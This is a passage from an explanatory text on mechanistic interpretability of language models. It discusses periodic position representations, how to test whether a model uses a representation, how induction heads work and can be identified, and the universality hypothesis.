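The slow wave makes half a turn over the whole line, so distant counts don't coincide, but neighbouring counts have a cosine similarity of 0.999 and are hard to tell apart. Adding the faster wave lowers this to 0.975. The ripples make the representation more precise, so dismissing them as noise would lose that detail. Karkada and colleagues prove a related result for word embeddings on a closed loop. When a linear probe reads a position using k directions, its lowest achievable squared error falls at least roughly as fast as 1/k.

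A curve can appear in a model's activations without the model using it. A direct test is to move the activation along the curve and see whether the behaviour changes to match, for example whether the line break comes earlier. The model's calculation may also differ from the one the curve's shape suggests. Karkada and colleagues cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who state in their title that Llama, a family of language models, "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts". So a model whose activations for the months form a perfect circle might still find the fifth month after November by adding ordinary numbers.

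### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated passage. In the example that Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The usual mechanism has three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each word's residual stream a record of the word before it. The stream for "Sally" now records that "Aunt" came before.
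2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head gives most of its attention to the position whose record matches the current word.
3. The head copies the word at that position, which raises the score for "Sally" as the next word.

The ideal rule works for any pair of words, so it has a symmetry. If we rename the words throughout the text, the prediction changes in the same way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table of how well each word matches each recorded word has 2.5 billion entries. Under this symmetry, the entries take only two values, one for identical words and one for different words. A real head also has a residual, since it may match some words more strongly than others or accept near matches.

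This symmetry describes behavior within one head. Induction heads also recur in different places and different models, and no known transformation turns one into another. The motif is a pattern of roles in which one head records the previous word, and a later head matches that record to the current word and copies the word that came next. The weights of two induction heads can look unrelated even if both follow the rule.

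Finding one induction head therefore saves less work than finding one curve detector. Researchers can use a curve template to predict the weights of other curve detectors, but finding an induction head only tells them what to test for in other heads. They can give a model a random sequence of words twice and look for heads that, in the second copy, attend to the word that followed the current word in the first. A head that passes behaves like an induction head on that text. The test doesn't identify the earlier heads that supply its input, show how strict its matching is, or reveal what else it does on ordinary text. Researchers still have to study these separately for each head.

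According to Sawant and Krejčí, induction heads appear suddenly during training, as the error rate drops sharply. To study this, researchers held selected activations fixed while the network trained and divided the mechanism into three sub-circuits. Two heads that pass the same test at the end of training could still differ in one of these sub-circuits, which is another reason for caution.

Sawant and Krejčí connect such findings to the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They argue that if the hypothesis were false, efforts to understand language models would almost certainly fail, because every network would need a new explanation. That is too strong, since a full explanation of one widely used model would be valuable even if it applied to no other. Induction heads support a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which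 models share methods but not the details of their weights.
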